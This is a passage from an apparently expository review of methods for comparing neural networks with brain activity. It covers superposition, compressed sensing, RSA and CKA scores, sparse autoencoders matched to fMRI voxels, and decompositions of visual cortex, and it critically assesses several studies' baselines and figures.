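The lower half of the table shows that superposition isn't the only cause of low scores. With 100 neurons, the features no longer outnumber the neurons and regression is perfect, but RSA and CKA still reach only 0.50, because random patterns overlap by chance even when there are enough neurons to keep them separate. Unequal emphasis on features can also lower these scores. Suppose one system has one neuron for each of two features, and another has ten identical neurons for the first feature and one for the second. No neuron mixes the features, and regression works perfectly in both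 directions, but the CKA score is 0.77. *Contravariance Theory* describes how RSA and CKA depend on the scale of features and on how many copies of them a system holds.

Recording too few of a system's neurons lowers similarity scores much as having too few neurons does. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) shows that CKA falls as researchers sample fewer neurons, and calls the result "completely misleading" for very small samples. In the random model, an electrode array that records 20 neurons from a population of thousands gives the same expected score of 0.17 as a system with 20 neurons. A low score between a network and a set of recorded cells therefore isn't evidence that either one uses superposition.

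### Recovering 100 features from 20 neurons

With 20 neurons and 100 features, the equation y = Az has infinitely many solutions for z, but the system can still preserve the information about the features. Compressed sensing, a theory that Emmanuel Candès, David Donoho and others set out in 2006, shows that if at most k features are active at a time, there can be a single solution with at most k nonzero entries. A classical way to find it is to choose the solution whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values.

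This works if A roughly preserves the distances between sparse lists of features, as random matrices very probably do, and if the number of neurons is at least about

k ln(n/k)

For 100 features, the formula gives a threshold of roughly 15 neurons when 5 features are active at a time and 23 when 10 are active, though the true threshold may differ by a constant factor. By this estimate, the features should still be recoverable from two systems with 20 neurons and 5 active features, although the systems' expected RSA score is 0.17. If the systems have too few neurons for recovery, Liu and colleagues accept that part of the low score is correct, because a system that can't separate two features differs from one that can.

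Recovering features by compressed sensing takes a laborious search through possible solutions, which the next layer of a network doesn't do. It only computes weighted sums and applies a simple nonlinear function. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that if k features are active, reading them out with weighted sums alone takes a number of neurons that grows roughly with k² instead of k. Doubling the number of active features therefore requires about four times as many neurons for a linear read-out, but only about twice as many for a search. Adding an offset and an activation function to the read-out doesn't help much. Two systems could therefore hold the same features, as measured by what a search can recover, while the rest of each system has easy access to different ones. Whether a low similarity score is then misleading depends on whether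 the researcher wants to compare the features that a search could recover or those that the rest of the system can easily use.

The same difficulty affects SAEs. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an SAE's encoder can't recover every sparse combination of features exactly, even where compressed sensing guarantees that a better method could. On artificial data with 16 features (3 active at a time) and 8 neurons, more complex encoders inferred the features more accurately with little extra computation. If SAE latents raise an alignment score only part of the way to 1, the encoder may cause some of the remaining gap.

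### Pairs that share less can score higher

Liu and colleagues show that similarity scores can also rank models wrongly, because packing features together doesn't lower every score by the same amount. In the random model, if two equally large systems share only a fraction of their features, the expected score is multiplied by that fraction. Suppose two systems with 20 neurons each share all 100 features. Their expected score is 0.17. Two systems with 50 neurons each would have an expected score of 0.33 if they shared all 100 features. If they share only 60, their expected score is 0.6 × 0.33, or 0.20, so the pair with less in common scores higher. Liu and colleagues call this rank inversion.

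Each simulated system had 1,000 features, and the shared fraction varied from 0.2 to 1. One system had three times the number of neurons given by the recovery formula, and the other had between one and three times that number. Rank inversion occurred at every sparsity level tested. By the formula, every system had enough neurons for recovery, so the inversion came from packing rather than lost information.

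This is a problem for ranking networks by their similarity to the brain, because a wide network could score higher than a narrow one by having more neurons per feature, even if the narrow network shares more features with visual cortex. Liu and colleagues suggest that the same effect could explain why larger networks tend to resemble one another more. But that trend is disputed. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the usual estimate of CKA is too high when researchers have a limited number of images. Liu and colleagues reply that their theory assumes unlimited data. The bias therefore doesn't affect the theory, but it could still affect the trend they want to explain.

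They fault how researchers interpret RSA, CKA and regression scores, not the methods themselves. In their view, the scores measure how similar two systems' patterns of activity are up to a linear transformation, and researchers go wrong when they treat them as a measure of shared features. The distinction is useful, though I would not draw it too sharply. A network may give cats and dogs overlapping patterns because it has learned that they are alike. That overlap is arguably part of what the network represents, but their formula attributes every overlap to how features are encoded.

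### Simulations with trained networks

Random patterns are an unfavourable case, because training might lead two networks to similar arrangements. Liu and colleagues therefore also trained small networks to compress artificial features into fewer neurons and recover them:

ẑ = TopK(EDz)

Here D compresses the n features into m neurons and E expands them again. They call this a supervised SAE because training uses the true features as its target. They trained two such networks on the same features with different seeds, then used regression to predict the second network's neurons from the first network's neurons and, separately, from the first network's recovered features.

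Predictions from neurons got worse as compression increased, so the two networks had learned different arrangements on their own. Predictions from the recovered features stayed close to perfect until there were too few neurons for recovery. The design almost guarantees this second result, because the target neurons are weighted sums of the true features, so any network that recovers those features will predict the target neurons well. The experiment also gives evidence that training can find a simple encoder that comes close to full recovery. The theorem about SAE encoders leaves this possible because it rules out only exact recovery.

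Liu and colleagues then repeated the comparison with ordinary TopK SAEs, whose training doesn't use the true features. Their latents recovered some of the lost alignment, but less than the supervised version did. The task is harder because the SAE has to learn the patterns in A as well as the strengths in z. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives some reason to think a correct answer exists. If the data contain enough different combinations of features, any equally economical dictionary that rebuilds the activity perfectly is either the true one or sometimes needs at least twice as many features to describe an input. The theorem doesn't establish whether training will find the true dictionary, and the instability of SAEs across seeds suggests that it often doesn't.

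### The test on DINO and CLIP

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on real networks, using CLIP and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. They trained TopK SAEs with twice as many latents as neurons and 64 active latents, then compared 630 pairs of sublayers (stages within the networks' layers) on 10,000 images held out from training. Similarity scores were higher for latents than for neurons, as the theory predicts. The abstract also mentions language models, but the experiments cover only vision.

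This result is much weaker evidence than the simulations because the SAEs in each pair were trained jointly, rather than separately on each sublayer. The loss rewarded latents for reconstructing the activity of both sublayers, which directly encourages the two sets of latents to carry the same information. The alignment score then measures how much the two sets have in common.

Suppose one network has a feature for cows but none for grass, and another has a feature for grass but none for cows. In photographs, cows usually stand on grass. A latent for a cow on grass helps to reconstruct the activity of both networks, so joint training may produce one in each network's SAE. These latents would match better than the original features, though the networks share neither feature. Testing on new photographs would not reveal the problem, because cows usually stand on grass in those too.

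The obvious control is to train each SAE separately and repeat the comparison, but the appendix that describes the joint loss doesn't report one. Another would be to train SAEs jointly on a trained network and one with random weights. If the latents' scores rose there too, joint training would be a likely cause. Longon and colleagues did train their SAEs separately, and they found that regression between two sets of latents mostly gave worse results than regression between neurons. Their networks and scores differ from those in this test, so the contrast doesn't prove that joint training caused the gain, but it does make the missing control more important.

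There are 630 ways to pair 36 sublayers. If the sublayers come from only two networks, at most 324 of the pairs combine DINO with CLIP, and at least 306 compare a network with itself. Pairs from the same network are a poor test of what happens when two systems pack their features independently. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the activity it receives, so features can keep the same patterns from one layer to the next.

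Vision models also may not be sparse enough for recovery. For *Prisma*, a software toolkit for studying vision models, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 49,152 latents on CLIP layers of 768 neurons. In one version of CLIP, more than 500 latents were active for each patch of an image, compared with 12 to 74 for each token in a small language model. If the latents corresponded to real features, the formula would require about 2,300 neurons, three times as many as the layer has. With 64 active features, it would require only 425. But Joseph and colleagues still found polysemantic latents in SAEs limited to 64 or 128 active latents, and suspect that the limit may need to be higher. They also suggest that current SAEs, designed for language models, may simply describe images inefficiently. Until researchers know how sparse these layers are, compressed sensing can't guarantee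 that their features are recoverable.

### How different are real arrangements?

These problems leave the size of the effect outside simulations uncertain, but they don't affect the mathematics. Liu and colleagues give reasons why the effect may be smaller than their formula predicts.

Real features are correlated, which makes the drop in RSA and CKA scores smaller, as it does with soft matching. If every pair among the 100 features correlates at 0.2, the expected RSA or CKA score in the random model rises from 0.17 to about 0.49 with 20 neurons, and from 0.33 to about 0.70 with 50. This happens because correlated features partly rise and fall together, and both systems reproduce this shared variation however they arrange the individual features. Real correlations are less uniform, so these figures show only how sensitive the prediction is to correlation.

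Liu and colleagues also note that the tuning of neurons to features is conserved across individuals and even species, so superposition may only slightly lower similarity scores between two brains. It could still lower them a lot between a brain and an artificial network, because the two develop under very different conditions.

Liu and colleagues did not test biological recordings. Using fMRI would complicate such a test because a voxel can mix features even if each of its neurons responds to only one. A low similarity score between a network and a set of voxels could therefore come from superposition in the network, superposition in the brain's neurons, or the size of the voxels.

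## Matching one model feature to one brain voxel

RSA and regression describe a whole layer and a whole stretch of cortex at once. Longon and colleagues use a regression that combines all the latents to predict a voxel. *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a method called SAE-BrainMap to find the single latent that most resembles each voxel. If the match is good, the latent's top images suggest what the voxel responds to. But one of the thousands of latents will always be the closest match, even if it resembles the voxel only weakly.

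### From latents to a map of the cortex

Mao and colleagues used six vision models: two from CLIP (a transformer and a ResNet50), a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, DINOv2, MAE (trained to fill in hidden parts of images) and SAM (trained to outline objects). They trained a separate SAE with an L1 penalty on each layer of each model. Each SAE had 16 latents per neuron, so the SAE for a transformer layer with 768 neurons had 12,288 latents.

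The SAEs received one summary vector per image instead of one for each patch. This makes matching harder in early visual cortex, where a voxel responds to a small part of the visual field, because a summary of the whole image may not preserve what appeared in that part.

The brain data came from all eight NSD participants and covered nine areas: V1, V2, V3, V4 and the patches that respond most to faces, bodies, places, words and food. For each participant, the researchers ran about 9,000 photographs through the models and standardised each latent's values to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each latent's values and each voxel's responses across the photographs, which is the same as the correlation for standardised values.

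Mao and colleagues then paired every voxel with its most similar latent in each layer. They call the resulting list a voxel dictionary. It is a lookup table, unlike the dictionaries that other researchers learn from brain scans. Mao and colleagues also recorded which layer contained each voxel's best match, and coloured the cortical surface by layer.

### One high maximum and many modest matches

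The abstract reports a maximum similarity of 0.76, for the best-matched voxel in one participant. The average over voxels is much lower, between 0.20 and 0.29 depending on the participant, even when each voxel is paired with its best match from all six models. The table gives each model's average over the eight participants.

| Model | Average best match with a latent | Average similarity of encoding-model predictions | Agreement of voxel dictionary with encoding weights |
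|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP transformer | 0.233 | 0.275 | 0.188 |
| CLIP ResNet50 | 0.231 | 0.190 | 0.357 |
| MAE | 0.225 | 0.223 | 0.501 |
| DINOv2 | 0.216 | 0.264 | 0.194 |
| ImageNet transformer | 0.207 | 0.259 | 0.216 |
| SAM | 0.198 | 0.242 | 0.371 |

CLIP's transformer scores highest and SAM lowest, but their scores differ by only 0.035. A correlation of 0.24 corresponds to about 6 per cent of the variance in a voxel's responses. This percentage somewhat understates the result because the scores are not corrected for noise. With the typical noise ceiling of 0.60 that Allen and colleagues estimated, the same correlation would correspond to about 16 per cent of the variance that any model could explain.

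The maximum of 0.76 is inconsistent with the single-model results. It comes from a column that combines all six models, but the highest value for any single model in that participant is 0.644, for CLIP's ResNet50. These two values should be equal, as they are in the corresponding table for encoding models. Instead, the combined maximum is higher in all eight participants, by 0.09 to 0.12. The combined column may include a model or layer missing from the others, or come from a different run, but Mao and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The highest similarity that can be credited to a named model is therefore 0.64.

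### What chance alone would give

If a latent and a voxel have nothing to do with each other, their correlation over n images still varies around zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. For 9,000 images this is 0.0105. The best of many unrelated candidates will lie several standard deviations above zero. Treating the candidates as independent gives these expected values:

| Candidates for each voxel | Number | Expected best match by chance |
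|---|---|---|
| Neurons of one transformer layer | 768 | 0.033 |
| Latents of one layer | 12,288 | 0.041 |
| Latents of all twelve layers | 147,456 | 0.047 |

The observed averages are four to five times the last figure, so luck in choosing among noisy correlations can't explain them. Mao and colleagues used the same photographs to choose each latent and to measure its similarity. This inflates the score, but only slightly with this many photographs.

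This is a low bar, however, because it assumes latents that carry no information about the image. A latent with random weights would still carry some, since it would be a random mixture of the layer's activity. Suppose the best possible weighted sum of a layer's neurons correlates with a voxel at 0.30, which is close to what the encoding models achieved for CLIP. If the layer's activity varied equally along all 768 dimensions, the best of 12,288 random mixtures would correlate with the voxel at about 0.06. With 50 dimensions this rises to 0.16, and with 20 to 0.23, as high as CLIP's actual average. The correlation rises because, with fewer dimensions, at least one of the random directions is more likely to lie close to the best direction.

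The activity of a real layer varies much more along some dimensions than others, so the true figure presumably lies between these two. An untrained SAE, like those Klotz and colleagues used as a baseline, would settle this, but Mao and colleagues didn't report one. They also didn't apply the same procedure to the models' raw neurons, so their results can't show that latents match voxels better than neurons do. A fair test would also have to use equal numbers of latents and neurons, for instance by drawing 768 latents at random.

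### Similarity without sparsity

Mao and colleagues calculated their similarities from the values before ReLU, the step that makes latents sparse. They wanted the latents to resemble the fMRI signals, which they had also standardised, but they could have standardised the values after ReLU instead. The choice matters because a latent is described by the few images that activate it, while the similarity also depends on the latent's values for all the other images. In this invented example, the latent is active only for the portrait.

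| Photograph | Voxel response | Latent before ReLU | Latent after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Beach | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Forest | −1 | −4 | 0 |
| Cave | −2 | −5 | 0 |

The latent correlates with the voxel at 0.66 before ReLU and at zero after it. The match comes entirely from pictures without a face, perhaps because both the latent and the voxel vary with brightness. A researcher who saw that the latent's top image is a portrait would call the latent a face latent and conclude that the voxel responds to faces, even though the voxel's response to that portrait was only average.

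Before ReLU, a latent, like an encoding model, is a weighted sum of the layer's neurons plus a constant. An encoding model fitted to the same layer could have the same weights as any latent, so on the images used for fitting, the best encoding model must do at least as well as the best latent. Yet for CLIP's ResNet50, the encoding models averaged 0.190 and the single latents 0.231. Either the encoding models were poorly fitted or their test was harder. Mao and colleagues trained them on the same photographs they used to choose the latents, but with random shifts and noise added, and presumably tested them on other photographs. They take the similarity of the two scores as evidence that encoding models predict the brain well because individual latents resemble individual voxels, but the scores were obtained too differently to support this.

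### Latents for faces, bodies, places, words and food

The matches make sense where researchers already know what an area prefers. For each of the five category areas, Mao and colleagues took the latent in the last layer of CLIP's transformer that was most similar to the area's voxels, then found the five images in a separate collection that activated it most. These images matched the area's known preference for faces, bodies, scenes, words or food. The last layers of MAE and SAM gave no such latents for bodies, places or words, and the chosen latents responded to simpler visual properties.

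This is a useful check that the procedure can recover known preferences. But it relies on only five images per latent, and CLIP's neurons or random mixtures of them might have passed too. The food latent also resembled voxels in early visual cortex, which Mao and colleagues interpret as a sign that recognising food takes a lot of low-level information. A simpler possibility is that photographs of food share colours and textures. Jain and colleagues ran a separate experiment to address that possibility, but Mao and colleagues did nothing comparable.

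#### Does the voxel dictionary preserve the brain's organisation?

Mao and colleagues also tested whether the voxel dictionary groups voxels correctly. Each voxel has two lists of weights for a model's last layer, one from its matched latent and one from an encoding model. They compared the two lists using RSA, with pairs of voxels in place of pairs of images, and treated the encoding weights as the ground truth about cortical function. MAE scored highest, at 0.501, and CLIP's transformer scored lowest, at 0.188, as the last column of the table of models shows. In one participant, CLIP scored 0.048.

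CLIP, the model whose latents resemble voxels most closely, therefore does worst on the test of organisation. This may reflect flaws in the test rather than in CLIP. Encoding weights are a doubtful ground truth, because when neurons have overlapping activity, many different sets of weights can give nearly the same predictions. The last layer may also be the wrong one to test, since voxels in higher visual areas best matched CLIP's layers 10 and 11. But CLIP is the model at the centre of the study, and its score of 0.188 undermines the claim that the voxel dictionary keeps "a strong structural correspondence" with the encoding weights.

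### Reading CLIP layer by layer

In all the models, early visual areas matched low layers and category areas matched high ones, as expected. Mao and colleagues measure this with a hierarchy score. They label each voxel 0 if it is in V1 to V4 and 1 if it is in a category area, then calculate the cosine between these labels and the numbers of the best-matching layers. The score ranges from 0.87 for SAM to 0.94 for CLIP's transformer.

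This score is high even without a hierarchy. If every voxel matched the same layer, it would be 0.71 if half of the voxels belonged to category areas and 0.89 if four-fifths did. An ordinary correlation, which subtracts the averages first, would be a better measure. The maps of voxels to layers also depend on the method. Their similarity to maps from FactorTopy, an earlier technique, was only 0.22 for MAE and SAM, compared with 0.69 for CLIP's transformer.

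Mao and colleagues' most ambitious claim is that CLIP first turns low-level information from an image into high-level information and later reconstructs the low-level part. For each layer, they calculated the activity of every voxel's matched latent, averaged it over the photographs and displayed it at the voxel's place on the cortex. In the early layers, this activity was strongest in early visual areas. It then faded there and grew in areas for scenes and bodies, and in the last layers it returned to the early areas as well.

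An average over photographs is a poor measure of information. A latent with a value of 2 for every picture has a high average but can't distinguish between pictures, while one that alternates between −1 and 1 can distinguish some pictures despite averaging zero. Each layer also has its own SAE, so a change in the average between layers may reflect different latents or a different scale. Mao and colleagues report that the latents' activity varies more across images in later layers, and attribute this to richer semantic content. But the activity may vary more simply because it gets larger as each transformer layer adds to it. A direct test would measure how well each layer predicts the responses of voxels in early visual cortex to new photographs. If CLIP discards low-level information and rebuilds it, these predictions should get worse in the middle layers and then recover.

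A later version of the work, *SAEs-BrainMap* (Mao, 2026), makes more modest claims. It takes the 100 latents that correlate most with each area, rather than one, and uses CLIP with text prompts to check whether their top images fit the area's known preference. This replaces a reader's impression of five images with a measurement, though the check is not fully independent because the latents themselves come from CLIP. Mao now says the latents' selectivity appears consistent with known preferences. The abstract also presents brain activity mainly as a probe for finding interesting latents in a model. Weaker evidence is enough for that use, because a latent found this way can be tested in the model afterwards.

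### Matched baselines in a study of language

A design from language research addresses several of these problems. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) asked which kinds of latent make language models good at predicting brain activity. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) applied sparse features to the same part of cortex.

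Guo and colleagues trained SAEs on every fourth layer of two language models, GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4 sorted the latents into types according to the words that activated them, and two annotators checked a sample. Semantic latents respond to a shared meaning, such as emotional states, and syntactic latents respond to a grammatical role. Others respond to word forms or to how predictable the text is. The researchers then used ridge regression to predict the fMRI responses of eight people who had listened to about six hours of stories, and tested the predictions on stories not used in the fitting.

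In the best layer of GPT-2 XL, 41 per cent of the latents were semantic. A group that large might predict well regardless of what its latents represent, so Guo and colleagues compared it with two kinds of randomly chosen groups. The first kind had the same number of latents. The second had the same total variance in activity, because latents that vary strongly can have more influence on the regression, and included about 55 per cent of all latents.

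| Predictors | Average correlation with held-out brain responses |
|---|---|
| The layer's raw activity | 0.310 |
| All latents | 0.304 |
| Semantic latents | 0.285 |
| Random latents, matched for variance | 0.213 |
| Random latents, matched for number | 0.198 |
| Syntactic latents | 0.127 |

The semantic latents did nearly as well as the full set and clearly better than either random group, so neither size nor variance explains their advantage. The full set did no better than the raw activity, but the SAE let the researchers divide up the prediction by type.

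They also used three earlier bodies of neuroscience research to predict in advance which of five brain regions should respond to each of five kinds of meaning. They marked 10 of the 25 combinations. Seven combinations were statistically significant, and six of these were among the 10. The probability of so much overlap by chance is 0.007. The observed pattern correlated with the predicted one at 0.72, compared with 0.38 for principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing activity without sparsity.

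Guo and colleagues required each prediction to have support from at least two of the three research programmes, but they list only one for the link between events and inferior frontal cortex. They also report that replacing the semantic latents with their average values lowered the explained variance by 0.14, although the full model explained only 0.092. This is possible only if the altered predictions were worse than guessing the mean, which can happen when the regression weights stay fixed. With refitted weights, the correlation fell from 0.304 to 0.194, which is a more believable measure of what the semantic latents contribute.

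Vision researchers could sort latents into textures, object parts, whole objects and scenes, and predict which type should matter most in each visual area. Comparing these groups with random groups of latents would show whether the type matters, but because the random groups come from the same trained SAE, the comparison would also need raw neurons and an untrained SAE. For a voxel dictionary, researchers could use post-ReLU values on half of the photographs to choose a latent for each voxel, then report the similarity on the other half. Much of this would require no new training, since the trained models and code for *SAEs-BrainMap* are public.

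## Finding single-concept patterns in brain scans

Mao and colleagues started from a network's latents and looked for voxels that resembled them, so they could only find features that the network already had. Researchers can instead decompose brain responses directly and see which concepts emerge. Researchers did this before anyone applied SAEs to brain scans, and in 2022 one such analysis found an unexpected response to food.

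### The food component

*A Highly Selective Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex* (Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher, 2022) applies non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to responses in the ventral pathway of the NSD participants. NMF takes a table with one row per image and one column per voxel and rebuilds it as a sum of components. Each component has a strength for every image and a weight for every voxel, none of which can be negative.

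| Photograph | Voxel A | Voxel B |
|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 3 | 1 |
| Pizza | 1 | 2 |
| Family meal | 4 | 3 |

Both voxels respond to faces and to food. Two components reproduce the table exactly: a face component with strengths of 1, 0 and 1 for the three photographs, and a food component with strengths of 0, 1 and 1. The face and food weights are 3 and 1 for voxel A, and 1 and 2 for voxel B. With only two voxels, other components would fit equally well, but with thousands of voxels that have different mixtures, far fewer alternatives fit. NMF still can't show whether individual neurons in voxel A respond to both faces and food.

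Khosla and colleagues used an algorithm that received neither the images nor the positions of the voxels. It found about 20 components per person, five of which recurred across people. Four of the five responded most to scenes, faces, text and bodies respectively, as decades of earlier work would suggest, and the fifth responded to food. The researchers found these five components in four participants, registered their hypotheses publicly, and confirmed them in the other four. The first group's components explained about half of the repeatable variance in the second group's more reliable voxels.

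Food tends to be round, textured and warm in colour, so the researchers also tested whether these properties explained the component's response. After they accounted for visual properties, the response still correlated at 0.58 with ratings of how prominent food was in each photograph. It was also stronger for food than for other images that evoked similar activity in a late layer of AlexNet. The researchers then trained an encoding model to predict the component's response from CLIP's activity, and ran it on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. The thousand photographs with the highest predictions all contained food, even when the researchers converted all the photographs to greyscale.

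Fang, Khosla and Kanwisher (2024), in *Reassessing the Food Selective Component in Human Visual Cortex*, later scanned six new people and again found a stronger response to food in NSD photographs. The preference was weaker for pictures of tabletops and other surfaces within reach, and they found none for objects cut out and placed on a white background, so the component's selectivity may depend on context. The tests with the CLIP-based model had not revealed this. *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* offers a different explanation, that these areas respond to food as something people grasp, much as they respond to tools.

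### From voxel patterns to named concepts

In *BrainExplore*, Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such components. They divided each NSD participant's visual cortex into 19 regions and decomposed each region separately. Their methods all rebuild a response as a weighted sum of patterns across voxels but constrain those patterns differently.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the pattern that accounts for the most variance, then the perpendicular pattern that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. The brain's features have no obvious reason to be perpendicular, so a PCA pattern can easily blend several of them. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for patterns whose strengths vary as independently of each other as possible. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) only adds patterns together, so they can't cancel each other out. A sparse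 autoencoder (SAE) tends to combine only a few patterns at a time, and it can have more patterns than the region has voxels. Single voxels served as the baseline.

To name each pattern, the researchers collected the images for which it was strongest. A vision-language model captioned sixteen of these images per pattern, and a language model proposed descriptions that fitted at least half of the captions. They did this only for the 40 patterns per region and method whose top images were most similar according to CLIP, because covering every pattern would have been too expensive. Merging near-duplicates left about 1,300 concepts. To label every photograph with the concepts it showed, they used CLIP to shortlist 300 concepts and kept only those that a vision-language model confirmed twice.

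With these labels, the researchers could score any pattern against any concept without further captioning. The score is the share of the pattern's top images, the 0.2 per cent that activate it most, that show the concept. A correction for rare concepts can as much as double the score. If three of ten top images show surfing, the score is 0.3, and the correction can raise it to as much as 0.6. They used half of the images to choose the best matches and the other half to report their scores. If the 0.2 per cent applies to each half separately, only about ten photographs determine a pattern's score on real scans.

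The table shows the number of concepts that at least one pattern matched with a score above 0.5, averaged over the eight participants. For the second column, Wasserman and colleagues added an encoding model's predicted responses to about 120,000 photographs that no participant had seen.

| Method | Measured responses only | Predicted responses added |
|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 42 | 86 |
| PCA | 20 | 78 |
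| NMF | 19 | 61 |
| ICA | 11 | 207 |
| SAE | 104 | 219 |
| SAE and ICA combined | 105 | 250 |

With measured responses only, the SAE came first in all eight people and matched more than twice as many concepts as single voxels, the next best method. With predicted responses added, it led ICA by an average of only 12 concepts, about one standard error, and ICA matched more concepts in three of the eight people. The SAE had a clearer lead at a stricter threshold of 0.8, with 51 concepts to ICA's 34.

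Some of the patterns are much more specific than the usual labels for these regions. Wasserman and colleagues found examples with both of the leading methods, ICA and the SAE. In a region known for its response to bodies, ICA produced patterns for soccer, frisbee and jumping, and the SAE produced patterns for surfing, tennis, brushing teeth and neckties. In the parahippocampal place area, the SAE produced separate patterns for landscapes, kitchens, stone buildings and commercial buildings. The SAE's patterns also looked more compact on maps of the cortex, although it had no information about where the voxels were.

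Evidence that these concepts belong to particular regions is weaker. In the body region, two participants shared on average 84 per cent of the concepts found in either. The researchers calculated a baseline for this overlap by assigning regions to people at random. Overlap was significantly above the baseline in only two of nine regions for pairs of people, and in six of nine for all eight people together. Many concepts therefore seem to appear in several regions.

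### Did the SAE simply have more patterns to offer?

The main results pool four SAEs, which together have nine latents per voxel. The voxel baseline has two candidates per voxel, because each voxel's unusually weak responses also count as a pattern. Each ICA run has only as many components as PCA needs to explain 90, 95 or 98 per cent of the variance.

Extra candidates produce more matches by chance, so it matters that the researchers chose matches on one set of images and scored them on another. In the first participant, the SAE with four latents per voxel and the strongest sparsity penalty matched 25.0 per cent of the concepts on the half of the images used for choosing. On the other half, it matched 15.7 per cent, a drop of more than a third.

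A larger set of candidates also has a better chance of containing a genuine match. But dictionary size can't explain the whole advantage, because sparsity helped even when the dictionary was small. On the half of the data used for choosing, an SAE with one latent for every two voxels and the strongest sparsity penalty matched 22.0 per cent of the concepts. An SAE with eight times as many latents and no penalty matched 18.2 per cent, despite having more chances of a lucky match.

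Wasserman and colleagues did not compare equal numbers of patterns from each method, or include an untrained SAE like the one Klotz and colleagues used. The concept list came from the patterns of the methods being compared, so it may also favour methods that supplied more of those patterns.

Many of the "thousands of interpretable patterns" claimed in the abstract match the same concepts. With measured responses only, the pooled SAEs produced about 30,000 patterns that matched some concept at a score above 0.5, even after the researchers removed near-duplicates. On average, these patterns matched only 104 different concepts, an average of hundreds of patterns per concept. The number of concepts is therefore a better guide to how much of the brain's visual vocabulary a method has found.

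### Brain responses that no brain produced

The predicted responses come from an encoding model trained on scans of many people, described in *The Wisdom of a Crowd of Brains* (Beliy, Wasserman and colleagues, 2024). The model adapts DINOv2's activity at five depths to the task and combines it with 256 learned numbers for each voxel. These numbers determine which parts of the image and which features affect the voxel's predicted response. In the four NSD participants who completed every session, the model explained 69 per cent of the variance that any model could explain.

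An encoding model can predict a voxel's responses accurately by using a feature that the voxel does not respond to. Suppose a voxel responds to outstretched arms, and DINOv2 has a feature for frisbees. People in frisbee photographs usually have their arms stretched out, so the encoding model may use the frisbee feature to predict the voxel. It will then wrongly predict a strong response to a frisbee lying on the grass. An SAE trained on many such predictions could learn a frisbee pattern that came from DINOv2 rather than the brain. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) notes more generally that two encoding models can be equally accurate on new data but differ in which images they predict would activate a region most.

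*Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the same encoding model to test how much the image network contributes. The researchers withheld all of a person's scans for a broad category, such as animals, and used the model to predict the missing responses. They used these predictions to train a decoder, a network that reconstructs pictures from scans, and tested it on the person's real scans. The table shows how often its reconstructions contained the right object from the withheld category.

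| Responses to the withheld concept used to train the decoder | Correct objects |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7% |
| Predicted, by a model trained on no one's scans for the concept | 21.8% |
| Predicted, by a model trained on other people's scans for the concept | 27.9% |
| Real | 41.1% |

The model behind the second row was never given a brain response to the concept, so its information about the concept must have come from DINOv2. When Kim and colleagues replaced the pretrained image network with one that had random weights, the benefit almost vanished. A dictionary trained on predicted responses therefore picks up features from the image network. But the brain's real responses to animals must at least partly resemble the predictions, because these features helped to decode real scans.

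If researchers train a "brain" dictionary partly on responses derived from DINOv2, using it to test brain-AI alignment is circular, because some of its resemblance to DINOv2's latents was there from the start. Dictionaries trained only on measured responses avoid this problem, and the SAE also has its clearest advantage on them. Even their concept labels depend on CLIP and other models, though, so a pattern that those models can't label will look uninterpretable.

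### What a check on real scans can settle

Wasserman and colleagues emphasise that they verified all their interpretations on measured responses. But when they added predicted responses, they averaged the scores for the two types. A concept that scored 0.2 on measured responses and 0.9 on predicted ones would therefore pass with an average of 0.55.

An appendix separates the two ways in which the predictions could help, by improving the patterns or by making them easier to match. These are the shares of concepts matched in the first participant:

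| Method | Trained and scored on measured responses | Predictions added to training | Predictions added to training and scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 2.9% | 3.8% | 6.6% |
| PCA | 2.4% | 1.8% | 7.3% |
| NMF | 1.4% | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| ICA | 0.8% | 10.0% | 18.3% |
| SAE | 6.2% | 8.2% | 17.4% |

Single voxels need no training, so their first two figures should be identical. They come from different tables in the paper, and the mismatch suggests that differences of about one percentage point mean little.

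ICA's improvement from 0.8 to 10.0 per cent is far larger than that. The scoring here used only real scans, so training on predictions must have helped ICA find patterns that real brains also produce, presumably because the predictions are less noisy and far more numerous. The SAE gained much less from the extra training data, and ICA overtook it. Most of the SAE's improvement came from the last step, which changed only the scoring. The number for single voxels also rose in that step, although the voxels were the same. Some of this rise may be legitimate, since averaging over more images and removing noise makes a real preference easier to detect. The rest may reflect concepts that are clearer in DINOv2 than in the brain, and the scores can't separate the two.

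A match on real scans establishes that a pattern is not just an artifact of the encoding model, but a "frisbee" pattern could still be a response to the players or the grass. The food component had passed far more demanding tests on real scans before Fang and colleagues found that it showed no preference for food on a white background. Wasserman and colleagues accept that they need targeted experiments to confirm their new patterns. Edited photographs like those of Klotz and colleagues, with the frisbee removed, would be a good start.

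### Switching off latents in a mouse decoder

Researchers can switch off one of these patterns in a network trained on brain recordings to see what depends on it, which they can't do in a person's brain. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) worked with POYO+, a transformer trained on recordings from 256 mice. It predicts what a mouse is seeing and doing from calcium imaging, which makes active neurons fluoresce. The researchers inserted a TopK SAE with 192 latents between POYO+'s last internal layer, which has 64 units, and its output.

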